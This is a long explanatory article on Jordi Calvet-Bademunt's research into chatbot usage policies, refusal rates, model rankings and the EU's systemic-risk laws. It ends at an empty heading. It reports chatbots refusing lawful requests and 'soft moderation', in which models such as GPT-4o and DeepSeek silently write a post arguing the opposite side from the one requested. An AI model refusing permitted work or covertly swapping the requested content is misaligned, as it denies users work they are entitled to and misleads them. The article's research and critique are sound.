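# Jordi Calvet-Bademunt on generative AI content policies and freedom of expression

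## Who Calvet-Bademunt is and why he treats chatbot rules as a free-speech question

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt is a policy researcher and former lawyer who works on freedom of expression online. Since 2024, much of his writing has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content in response to a user's request (a prompt). The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers publish usage policies that restrict what users may do or generate. The chatbots also decline some prompts outright, which he and his co-authors call a refusal or "hard moderation". He argues that many of these rules and refusals, along with some of the laws that governments are writing for AI, restrict lawful speech and access to information more than human rights law would allow a state to.

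He took a double degree in law and business administration at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, a Master of Laws at the College of Europe in Bruges and a master's in public administration at Harvard, where he specialised in technology and AI policy. His official biography, The Future of Free Speech's *Jordi Calvet-Bademunt*, also lists about a decade as a policy analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and as an associate in European law firms. He is now a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. His main texts on AI, nearly all of them joint work, are these:

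- February 2024: *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, a report on the policies and answers of six chatbots.
- April 2024: an article in The Conversation by Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt on why refusals are a free-speech problem.
- April 2025: "One Year Later", an update with Jacob Mchangama and Isabelle Anzabi.
- 2025: two articles with Mchangama, in Tech Policy Press and for MSNBC, on political attacks on "woke AI".
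- October 2025: *"That Violates My Policies"*, a much larger report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), with chapters by outside experts. It covers eight models and six jurisdictions.

For 2026 the think tank planned a second edition of the large report, with five more countries, newer models and a test for bias.

Mchangama, the recurring co-author in that list, leads the organisation. He is a research professor at Vanderbilt, the author of a history of free speech, and a senior fellow at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. The Future of Free Speech began as a joint project of Vanderbilt and Justitia, another think tank. The 2025 report acknowledges two funders, the Rising Tide Foundation and the Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation, as well as Vanderbilt. The 2024 report names no funders. In *Our Funding*, the organisation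 says its income comes from foundations and individual donors and that it has final authority over its methods and conclusions.

Neither foundation is an AI company, so the funding raises no obvious conflict of interest with the firms in the ranking. The organisation's purpose, which is to promote free speech, matters more. Both of its prompt tests consist of lawful requests, so they can show that a chatbot is too strict but not that it is too lax.

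### The Article 19 test

A usage policy typically applies to users everywhere, so a national constitution is a poor standard for judging it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama instead used the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that 173 countries have ratified. In the 2025 report, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues explain that they did not use the First Amendment to the US constitution, which they consider the strongest protection of speech, because it covers expression that many other democracies outlaw. Article 19 of the covenant protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A state may limit that freedom only if the limit is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

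Suppose a company's policy contains this invented clause: "You may not generate misleading or hateful content."

Legality requires a public rule that is precise enough for people to know how to behave. For companies, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept a published policy in place of a law. The invented clause is public but far from precise. "Misleading" could cover a satirical headline, a lawyer's one-sided brief or a novelist's lying narrator. Following the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert, they want a rule on false information to define the term and to state which harm triggers the rule and how likely that harm must be. For hate speech, they use four questions from the same office, all of which the clause leaves open: which groups the rule protects, what danger justifies it, what kind of content it covers, and which users, such as journalists, are exempt.

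The limit must also serve an aim on the covenant's list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Preventing falsehood is not on the list. A ban on invented drug doses would serve public health, and a ban on fake polling dates would serve the rights of voters, but a ban on "misleading" content would cover far more than these. A ban on "hateful" content is easier to justify, because Article 20(2) of the covenant prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but that prohibition does not cover speech that is merely offensive.

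Even a limit on speech with a legitimate aim must be the least intrusive means that works, and proportionate to the interest it protects. For hate speech, the authors use the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guide that weighs the social context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form, the reach, and the likelihood of harm. They give most weight to reach and likelihood. A chatbot's answer goes to the one person who asked for it, while a social media post can reach thousands who did not. They would therefore apply most limits on hate speech at the point of publication, and have chatbot companies first try milder tools, such as settings that let users choose what they see. The argument about reach is weaker when someone wants to flood a platform, because they can ask a chatbot for a thousand variants of a post, and the platform then has to catch each one.

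A clause with a better chance of passing might read: "You may not generate content that incites violence or discrimination against people because of their nationality, race, ethnicity or religion; journalists and researchers may generate examples for their work." A company could defend every part of it. But it would allow much content that many people would call hateful, and its list of groups, taken from the treaties, omits sex, sexual orientation and disability. A former special rapporteur answered that companies may go further than the treaties if they explain why in advance. That seems sensible, and it makes the test less strict than it first appears.

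### The argument and the right to receive

Pieced together from the two reports and the Conversation article, the case runs as follows.

1. Freedom of expression includes seeking and receiving information as well as speaking.
2. Chatbots are becoming a main route to information, and companies are building them into search engines, email and word processors.
3. A chatbot that refuses a lawful request therefore narrows what its user can find and say.
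4. Companies should restrict only what passes the Article 19 test.

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister, voiced the most common objection to treating chatbot rules as a free-speech question in July 2025, after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, posted insults about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," Gawkowski told a radio station (quoted in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible*, 2025).

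Calvet-Bademunt can agree with all of this, because the right he relies on belongs to the user. Mchangama writes in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators* that the fact that a machine produced some speech "does not negate the human right to receive it".

American law may also treat chatbot rules as a free-speech question, for either of two reasons, according to a speaker in Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*. The first is that the Supreme Court has long recognised the interests of listeners. The second depends on what harm the government is trying to prevent. If the harm occurs only because somebody reads the output and then suffers distress or does something unwise, the government is regulating speech, whatever produced it. The question is being litigated in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the maker of a companion chatbot. FIRE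 filed a brief in the case arguing that the First Amendment covers AI output, and warns that without that protection officials could dictate what chatbots produce.

*Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, illustrates the idea with two imagined laws. One bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for instance by giving weapons instructions or generating dangerous conspiracy theories. The other bans chatbots unless their developers can show that they are politically unbiased. Neither law stops anyone from speaking, but under the Article 19 test both limit expression and need a justification, because users could no longer receive certain answers. The ban on weapons instructions would be easy to justify, but the phrase "dangerous conspiracy theories" would raise the same problem as "misleading".

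But both of these are laws. A right to receive information ordinarily protects a listener from a third party who blocks a willing speaker, as a government does when it orders OpenAI to keep ChatGPT off a subject. When OpenAI makes the same choice unprompted, there is no third party, only an unwilling supplier. So the reply to Gawkowski works well against governments, but the case against companies needs a different basis.

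### What a refusal costs the user

The claim that chatbots are becoming a main route to information was partly a forecast in 2024, and it has held up. According to the two reports, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and was on course for 700 million by August 2025. It is less clear what people use it for. In a 2023 survey quoted in the earlier report, about a third of American users turned to generative AI to learn about topics that interested them, and 38 percent were "messing around". These figures don't measure how many people depend on a chatbot for contested political questions. Calvet-Bademunt and his colleagues sensibly exempt narrow tools such as customer-service bots from their claim, since strict controls there do not cut anybody off from debate.

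In the 2024 test of general chatbots, most refusals were responses to requests to draft a Facebook post. The chatbots usually listed the arguments for a controversial view when asked for them. Users could therefore still get the information but lost help in expressing it, which is a real loss but a smaller one than the phrase "access to information" suggests.

The user could also go to another chatbot. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argued in 2024 that people had "limited alternatives", because every major free chatbot had restrictive policies and most AI start-ups depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Their own test results did not fit this claim well even then, since the chatbot of the Israeli company AI21 Labs produced the requested content 93 percent of the time. The argument was even weaker by October 2025, because the team found that several large companies' models would handle nearly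 all of its prompts, and three of the eight models had open weights, so others could download and run them.

There is also some tension in the Conversation article. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt warn there that refusals can push users towards chatbots that specialise in hateful content, which can only happen if users are able to leave. The two claims are compatible if all the mainstream chatbots are strict and only fringe ones are permissive. That is roughly how they described the situation in early 2024, but not how they describe it in their later report.

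A better defence is that people switch chatbots only when they notice something missing. They can see a refusal but not the slant in an answer, least of all in a search engine or a word processor that came with the computer. Evidence of slanted answers comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the board found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. It called the possible result "free speech infringements by proxy". According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the board could not determine the cause, but suggested both biases in the training data and companies' caution about liability. A better usage policy would not fix the problem if the training data is the cause.

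### What companies owe their users

Human rights treaties bind states, so Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama concede that AI developers have no legal duty to follow the covenant. They rely instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe respect for human rights as "a global standard of expected conduct for all business enterprises". Google and Anthropic had publicly endorsed human rights standards by 2024, and the 2025 report adds Meta.

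That establishes a moral responsibility, though perhaps not the one the authors need. A company can respect free expression, in the sense of not interfering with it, and still decline to write a particular Facebook post, much as a newspaper can decline a letter. So the authors add that a handful of companies should hold themselves to a higher standard because they have an outsize effect on what people can find out. Much of the case against companies therefore depends on market concentration, the part of the 2024 analysis that has held up least well.

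The 2024 report also grants the companies "their own freedom of expression to determine the content they provide". Calvet-Bademunt's colleagues make a stronger claim about social media platforms. In its review of the year, The Future of Free Speech (2025) describes a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission in which Ashkhen Kazaryan and others at the think tank defended platforms' moderation and ranking choices as protected editorial judgments. If that holds for a feed of other people's posts, it presumably also holds for a company's decisions about what its own chatbot writes.

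The two positions are compatible as long as compliance by companies is voluntary, as it was in 2024. The report recommended that AI providers commit explicitly to freedom of expression and publish periodic reviews of how their policies affect it. But the Conversation article also describes chatbots as often "censoring" output, a word that gets its force from its association with state censorship.

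One argument for the Article 19 test holds even if companies owe their users nothing. A vague policy makes it easier for officials to pressure a company informally, which Americans call "jawboning", because the company cannot point to a clear rule about what its chatbot may produce. After Gemini answered that some experts had characterised policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist, the Indian government accused Google of breaking the law. According to Mchangama, writing for FIRE, Google then restricted Gemini's answers about Modi for much of 2024. A precise rule would have given Google a stated reason to refuse, though it would not have ended the government's pressure. Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur, has argued more generally that companies whose rules rest on human rights standards are better placed to resist states that want legitimate speech removed.

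Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors accept blocks on child sexual abuse material, bomb-making manuals, plans for school shootings, malware, biological hazards and help with crimes, and they want firm action on any existential risk. For hate speech and misinformation that falls short of such harms, the Conversation article recommends that chatbots answer and add context or countervailing facts. The 2025 report, however, treats "soft moderation", in which a chatbot answers but adds or substitutes arguments against what the user requested, as a possible restriction in its own right. The advice to companies would be clearer if it distinguished adding a counterargument from replacing the requested text with one.

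### What the public would allow

The Future of Free Speech has also collected evidence that is awkward for its own position. In October 2024, the polling firm YouGov and its partners surveyed more than 52,000 people in 33 countries for the organisation. Support for free speech in general ranged from 54 to 88 percent across the countries, but it was lower when the questions involved AI (The Future of Free Speech, 2025). In every country, fewer than half the respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, and no more than 38 percent approved of deepfakes of politicians (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video). Regulation by governments and technology companies together was the most popular option in every country except Taiwan.

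Mchangama told the reporter Angele Latham that most Americans would allow someone to insult the flag, but that far fewer would allow the same insult if AI generated it. This difference is a problem for any argument that treats a chatbot as just another medium, like a pen or a printing press. It also suggests that companies with strict chatbot rules are giving many of their customers what they want.

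Mchangama answers that democracies "are not mere megaphones for majorities". As a point about rights, this is correct, because a right that lapsed whenever most people disliked its use would protect very little. The survey also leaves the central complaint largely untested. Respondents judged flag insults, offence to religion or minorities, and political deepfakes, whereas most of the prompts in the 2024 report were for arguments or posts on ordinary political disputes such as abortion and quotas for women. People may well be more tolerant of those. Many are also wary of government regulation, with 69 percent of respondents in a May 2025 FIRE poll at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

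## What the reports found in chatbot policies and answers

The case against the companies depends on whether their usage policies are vague and too broad, and whether their chatbots refuse lawful requests. Calvet-Bademunt and his colleagues measured both in two full studies, published in February 2024 and October 2025. Between the two, the policies improved slightly while refusals fell sharply, so it is doubtful that the wording of the policies caused the refusals.

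### The 2024 snapshot

In January 2024 Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected the rules of six free chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Inflection's Pi, Cohere's Coral and AI21 Labs' chat. All six restricted hate speech and some form of misinformation. None of the hate-speech rules clearly answered any of the special rapporteur's four questions. Only Cohere defined misinformation, and its definition specifically mentioned "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama feared this wording would let a company enforce an official line.

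They then applied the Rabat Plan to the hate-speech rules. They judged a chatbot's answer less worrying than a social media post on reach and likelihood of harm, and not obviously different on the other four factors. By that reasoning, chatbots should have looser hate-speech rules than social media, but they found stricter rules for chatbots. Eight large platforms protected an average of 12 categories of people by 2020, up from fewer than five in 2011, while no chatbot company limited protection to a closed list of categories.

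This stretches the Rabat test, which is meant for deciding whether a particular statement amounts to criminal incitement. Nobody can assess the intent or content of a whole technology. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the authors' stated assumption that only people who ask for hateful text will receive it.

For the practical test, they wrote 28 prompts asking for what they call "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that may hurt members of a group but is not incitement to hatred under international human rights law. Ten prompts asked what arguments people give for a view. The other 18 asked for Facebook posts, in opposing pairs. For example, one prompt asked for a post arguing that transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's tournaments, and the other asked for a post arguing that they should not. Each chatbot got each prompt once. Coral's answers were too muddled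 to score, which left five chatbots.

Those five chatbots refused 58 of 140 requests, or 41 percent, and 55 of the refusals were for posts. Of the 18 posts requested from each, ChatGPT wrote ten and Claude wrote none. The scoring was lenient. When asked why some people oppose transgender women's participation, Pi wrote 55 words on the arguments and 92 on why they were wrong, which counted as an answer.

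Nine pairs of posts requested from five chatbots make 45 comparisons. In 13 of them, the chatbot wrote one post and refused the other, and each time it wrote the one closer to the American left. Eleven of the 13 concerned three topics: transgender athletes, abortion, and whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call their evidence anecdotal, and so few topics can't establish a general bias. Claude was the only chatbot that showed no such tilt, because it refused every post. ChatGPT, which did show the tilt, responded to some requests with "I am committed to promoting balanced and unbiased information", according to Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) in their summary of the study.

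OpenAI offers developers a tool that tests whether text complies with its usage policies. ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts, but the tool flagged only one. Most of the refusals presumably came from how OpenAI had trained the model, and if so, a clearer policy would not have prevented them.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published the results. The blogger cautioned that this was "just one particular analysis", though consistent with other things they had seen, and asked for any reports with contrary conclusions. The think tank provided the first update in April 2025, when Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi reported that some models had become more open. Mchangama made a stronger claim to Big Think, saying that when the team reran its test after a year, "most models had become less speech restrictive".

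### Eight models and a score out of 66

For the October 2025 study, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) set out to rank what they call free-speech culture, a model's willingness to foster open dialogue and engage diverse perspectives. They answered 27 questions about each of eight models and sent the answers to the companies for comment. A model could earn up to 66 points:

- 16 for the company's terms and policies
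- 16 for its answers to prompts
- 10 for empowering users, for instance by supporting many languages
- 8 for openness about training
- 6 for a stated commitment to free speech
- 6 for transparency towards users
- 4 for the openness of the model itself

The prompt test had grown to 64 prompts per model, 24 asking for arguments and 40 for social media posts, or 512 prompts in all. New topics included Marine Le Pen's exclusion from the French presidential election, whether Jair Bolsonaro belonged in jail, blame for the war in Ukraine, and the status of Taiwan. The team counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, but accepted one that fulfilled the request and added counterarguments.

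The last column of the table below gives each model's score out of 50, excluding points for terms and policies.

| Model | Total score | Arguments written | Posts written | All prompts | Points without policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 100% | 68% | 80% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58.6% | 100% | 58% | 73% | 31.7 |
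| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58.4% | 100% | 85% | 91% | 34.6 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 57.9% | 100% | 93% | 95% | 35.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 45.8% | 100% | 93% | 95% | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 31.5% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 75% | 40% | 53% | 12.5 |

The six American and French models supplied arguments for every view the team asked about. The two Chinese models refused some of these requests, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. Most models refused requests for posts more often than requests for arguments. The exceptions were Grok, which wrote everything, and DeepSeek, which treated the two kinds of request almost alike. The authors suggest that companies are warier of anything that looks like advocacy. The results are consistent with that explanation, and the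 same gap appeared in the 2024 test.

Refusals fell at all three companies that appeared in both studies. Anthropic's model went from writing 36 percent of what the team asked for to 73 percent, Google's from 46 to 91, and OpenAI's from 71 to 80. The prompts changed between the studies, although just under two thirds of them asked for posts both times. In 2024 the team used free chatbots, whereas in 2025 it mostly tested the default models for paying customers, through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. To check whether the change in access affected the results, the team retried 12 prompts per model by hand in the ordinary chat interface and found no significant difference. The change in prompts is unlikely to explain a rise as large as Google's, but it could explain OpenAI's nine-point rise.

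Small gaps between models may not reflect real differences. GPT-5 beat Claude by four prompts out of 64, but the researchers ran each prompt only once per model, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try. Calvet-Bademunt and his colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested only in English and only each model's first reply.

The companies' policies had changed less than their chatbots' answers. xAI had no rule on hate speech or disinformation. Mistral was the only one of the seven companies with such rules to give a closed list of protected groups, but its terms of service had a second list ending in "etc.," which left the protected groups open-ended. Four companies now offered some definition of disinformation, but none tied its whole rule to a stated harm.

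Even these marks were generous. The team credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with evaluating their tools, choosing the least intrusive one and showing that it worked, based on system cards (the technical documents that accompany a model) and other public statements about reducing refusals. Meta, for instance, reported that Llama 4 refused under 2 percent of debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier model. Users may well welcome fewer refusals, but the decrease doesn't show that a hate-speech rule achieves its goal.

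The policies also don't predict the chatbots' answers. Anthropic had the most detailed definition of disinformation, yet Claude refused more prompts than any other Western model. Mistral earned 4 of the 16 points for policies, but its model wrote 95 percent of what the team requested. A vague policy poorly explains why a chatbot won't write a Facebook post, though it can still hurt a user whose account a company suspends under it and invite pressure from officials.

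### How Grok came first

Grok ranks first only because of its policy score. xAI received 11 of the 16 policy points, and the next best company, Anthropic, received 7. Without the policy scores, Grok drops to fourth, GPT-5 leads Llama 4 by 0.6 points, and the bottom three keep their ranks.

Small gaps in a composite ranking like this one mean very little, though large ones are robust. In the published version, only 1.6 points out of 66 separate second place from fifth, so different marks on one or two questions could change their order. Combining the columns also hides how the chatbots did on the prompts alone, which is what many users would most want to know. On that measure, Mistral moves up from sixth to joint second, and Claude falls from third to seventh.

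Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues don't rank on prompts alone because, they argue, good answers could later disappear, so companies need a durable framework that resists opaque policy changes. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the points for xAI. One could defend those points by arguing that a company with no restriction has nothing to justify under Article 19, but it's hard to call the absence of a rule a durable framework, since it gives users nothing to hold the company to.

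Grok's first place also looked awkward after users of X, around New Year 2026, got it to turn photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualised images. The scandal does not refute the finding that Grok answered all 64 prompts. The team tested text and used only lawful prompts, and its report calls safeguards against child sexual abuse material natural and necessary. But lawful prompts cannot show that a chatbot is too lax, so a model with no safeguards would also have scored 16 out of 16. It would be fair to call Grok the chatbot most willing to write lawful controversial text, which is a narrower title than best free-speech culture.

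### Answers that switch sides

The authors chose their prompts by consensus, so a critic could say that they picked the topics most likely to produce refusals. Their main reply was to publish a separate chapter by two Princeton researchers, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro, who took their topics from the news. In June 2025, Greene and Shapiro drew 50 headlines at random from 30 American news sources, ranging from the New York Times to Infowars. They used language models to turn the headlines into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models (GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3) to answer every question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side.

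No model refused anything, so outright refusals on ordinary political news had almost disappeared by mid-2025. The main study saw refusals because it focused on the most contested subjects.

Greene and Shapiro instead found soft moderation, with chatbots writing posts that argued the opposite of what they had requested. When they asked for a post on the "no" side, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each wrote one on the "yes" side 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Grok and 3 percent for Gemini. Asked to say that China was destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with missile materials, DeepSeek wrote a post about China's respect for international law. GPT-4o mostly would not argue against free speech. When asked for a post defending the suspension of a professor over comments on Gaza, it defended academic freedom.

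The switch is worse than a refusal in that users aren't told about it. A user who notices it can try again, but someone generating posts in bulk may not notice.

It is less clear whether all of this switching counts as moderation. The researchers told the models to find the arguments behind a "no" answer and turn them into a casual post that did not repeat the question, often for several questions at once, so a model could have argued the wrong side by mistake. Some of the "no" posts were also odd requests, such as one against event organisers putting safety first. GPT-4o also sorted the posts, and it agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. Random sorting errors would not explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek switched sides so much more often than Gemini, so the difference between models is probably real. The figures for single topics are much weaker evidence. For example, GPT-4o's figure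 for free speech is based on only five posts, four of which switched sides.

### A checklist for disinformation rules

Calvet-Bademunt returned to the policies in *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, a sole-authored position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper turns the Article 19 test into criteria that a machine-learning team can check while drafting a rule on misinformation or disinformation and the guidance for enforcing it. To meet the criteria, the team must define what the rule bans (legality), describe the harm the ban is supposed to prevent (legitimacy), and explain why a less restrictive measure would not be enough (necessity). He applied the criteria to the public policies of eight leading providers as they stood on 21 January 2026 and found recurring failures, including vague prohibitions, under-specified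 harms, and little discussion of alternatives.

He and Mchangama had found much the same faults two years earlier. A separate comparison, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), partly supports him. It lists only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having terms specifically against spreading misinformation, and describes Anthropic's as the most specific. The 2025 report had counted seven companies with such rules, but its count included bans on "misleading" people.

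The checklist would make rules clearer but not necessarily looser, because a detailed rule can forbid more than a vague one. Anthropic's list, which earned a pass for its definition in 2025, includes providing "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues". Read literally, that would cover a pastiche of a Victorian patent-medicine advertisement. The necessity criterion is supposed to catch such cases, but it is the hardest to check from a public document, since a company can list alternatives it never took seriously.

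### What other testers found

Six of the eight companies in the 2025 ranking, all but Meta and Mistral, had a newer model in at least one of two later tests. The larger test is SpeechMap, an open project that asks models to write contentious speech and publishes all its data. By its 2026 update, it had collected 569,000 responses from 269 models.

It broadly agrees with the think tank's ranking, with Mistral and xAI as the most permissive companies and Anthropic among the strictest. But Mistral had overtaken xAI because of a single xAI release, Grok 4.20, which completed 98.2 percent of the requests when it reasoned before answering and only 62.6 percent when it did not. Calvet-Bademunt and his colleagues, who had ranked xAI first, had warned about this kind of unannounced change.

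Completion rates differ far more between the think tank's test and SpeechMap than the rankings do. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 73 percent of the think tank's requests, while SpeechMap reports 29 percent for the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 36 percent with reasoning. Anthropic may have become stricter, but SpeechMap's harsher questions probably explain much of the gap. The results also depend on the judge, the language model SpeechMap uses to classify responses. Most of the replacements it considered agreed with its old judge, GPT-4o, on slightly under 80 percent of a sample. When it switched to one of xAI's models, the overall completion rate barely changed, but Anthropic's average fell by 3.6 points. A chatbot's refusal rate therefore means little without the list of requests and the name of the judge.

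The Oversight Board based its July 2026 finding about criticism of repressive governments on a narrower test. In March 2026 it sent prompts to ten models about five countries or territories that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It repeated every prompt five times, which the think tank had not done. Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The models refused 34 percent of these requests when the target was in the restrictive group and 14 percent when it was in the permissive group.

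Meta's Llama 4 had written 95 percent of what Calvet-Bademunt's team asked for, but in the Board's test a version of the same model refused 30 percent of the requests about the restrictive group, including all five for a flyer against Xi Jinping. It refused none about the permissive group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of the requests about the permissive group and 59 percent of those about the restrictive one. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

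The Board queried the models from Australia, so the models were not complying with the law where the user was. The Board suspects that they have absorbed restrictive laws and extended those laws' effect to other countries. The models may also have been cautious about the user's safety, since a flyer for a protest in Riyadh puts the user at more risk than one for a protest in London. Several refusals mentioned such dangers, although the Board notes that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. Responses to requests for a yes-or-no opinion also fit the safety explanation. Models declined 41 percent of these requests for each group, and when they advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, they often cited legal and physical risk.

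Taiwan fits neither explanation well. It has strong protections for speech, and protesters there face little risk, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for material critical of Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive countries.

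## The EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the duty to reduce systemic risk

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how strict their chatbots are. In the European Union, though, two laws require the biggest technology companies to look for large-scale harms and reduce them, and some of those harms involve speech. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act of 2024 covers AI. Both use the term "systemic risk", which Calvet-Bademunt argues is so vague that companies will block lawful speech to avoid a fine. He also worries about political pressure on companies, and enforcement so far supports that worry better than his prediction about blocking.

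### What the two laws require

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has systemic-risk duties | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models |
| Main duties | Assess risks every year and before launching critical new features, reduce them, and submit to audits | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and keep models secure |
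| Enforcer | European Commission | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, cited an estimate that eight models would qualify, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral.

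The Digital Services Act (DSA, 2022) lists areas of systemic risk rather than defining the term in one sentence. Article 34 covers risks that stem from the "design or functioning" of a service or from the way people use it. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

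The AI Act's duties in Article 55 come with a definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, be able to spread widely, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must result either from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or "the society as a whole". Unlike the DSA's list, this definition mentions neither illegal content nor freedom of expression, though freedom of expression is a fundamental right.

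In his 2024 article, Calvet-Bademunt asked whether content that promotes a protest, opposes abortion or takes a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict would count as a systemic risk. But his quotation of the AI Act's definition omits the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A much weaker model can write a leaflet against abortion, so the definition, read literally, probably doesn't cover such content.

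Recital 110, one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, makes this less certain. It lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the systemic risks, and weak models can produce plenty of that too. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't create duties. Even if Calvet-Bademunt's examples are wrong, his complaint that the law is unclear holds up, because a company's lawyers would still have to decide how much weight to give this recital.

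### Which law covers a chatbot

In *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (May 2024), Calvet-Bademunt and Joan Barata, a specialist in human rights and media law, analysed how the two laws overlap. A standalone chatbot does not fit the DSA well, because the DSA covers services that transmit, cache or host content. A chatbot that talks privately to a platform's users would in principle also fall outside the rules for that platform. AI tools built into platforms and search engines are harder to classify. If a model is part of a very large platform and meets the DSA's risk duties, the AI Act presumes that it also meets the AI Act's duties, unless it poses significant risks that the DSA does not cover.

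The DSA has since become more relevant to chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues report that by August 2025 Google had submitted a risk assessment for its AI search summaries, and that the Commission was considering whether to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had reported 41.3 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, just under the threshold for that designation. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The DSA's risk assessment is now the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one. The amendment also gave the Commission more power to supervise such systems under the AI Act.

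### From vague risks to blocked speech

Calvet-Bademunt argues that a company cannot tell from the laws' wording which negative effects on "society as a whole" the Commission will hold against it, or how to weigh free expression against public security. The Commission therefore has wide discretion, and it is a political body. Its technical staff apply the laws, but they answer to a commissioner who has usually had a career in politics. A fine could cost the largest companies billions, whereas they usually lose little by refusing to produce a lawful post, so a cautious company will block too much.

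In the EU chapter of the 2025 report, he and his colleagues later also doubted that the duties satisfy the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires limits on rights to be set out in law and proportionate, much as the Article 19 test does. Scholars they cite object that companies have to judge proportionality themselves, and do so against the risk being reduced instead of the law's wider aims. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* raises a related concern, that managing systemic risk may favour some perspectives and interests over others because the groups involved have unequal power and resources.

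Calvet-Bademunt's best evidence for the danger of political discretion is the conduct of Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the DSA until September 2024. During riots in the summer of 2023, Breton said that platforms could face shutdowns if they did not crack down on problematic content. He softened this position after 66 civil society organisations objected. That October, after Hamas attacked Israel, he sent letters to Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube in which he treated disinformation, which is mostly lawful, much like illegal content.

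According to four unnamed officials quoted by Politico, Breton also wanted the Commission to investigate X's handling of the conflict, and it did so within weeks. In August 2024 he warned Elon Musk about harmful content shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton resigned the following month.

An official can thus use a vague law to pressure a company without issuing a decision that a court could review. This is a serious weakness in both the DSA and the AI Act. But these episodes do not show that any company removed lawful speech as a result. The Trump interview went ahead, and public criticism made Breton back down at least once.

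### What the Commission has punished

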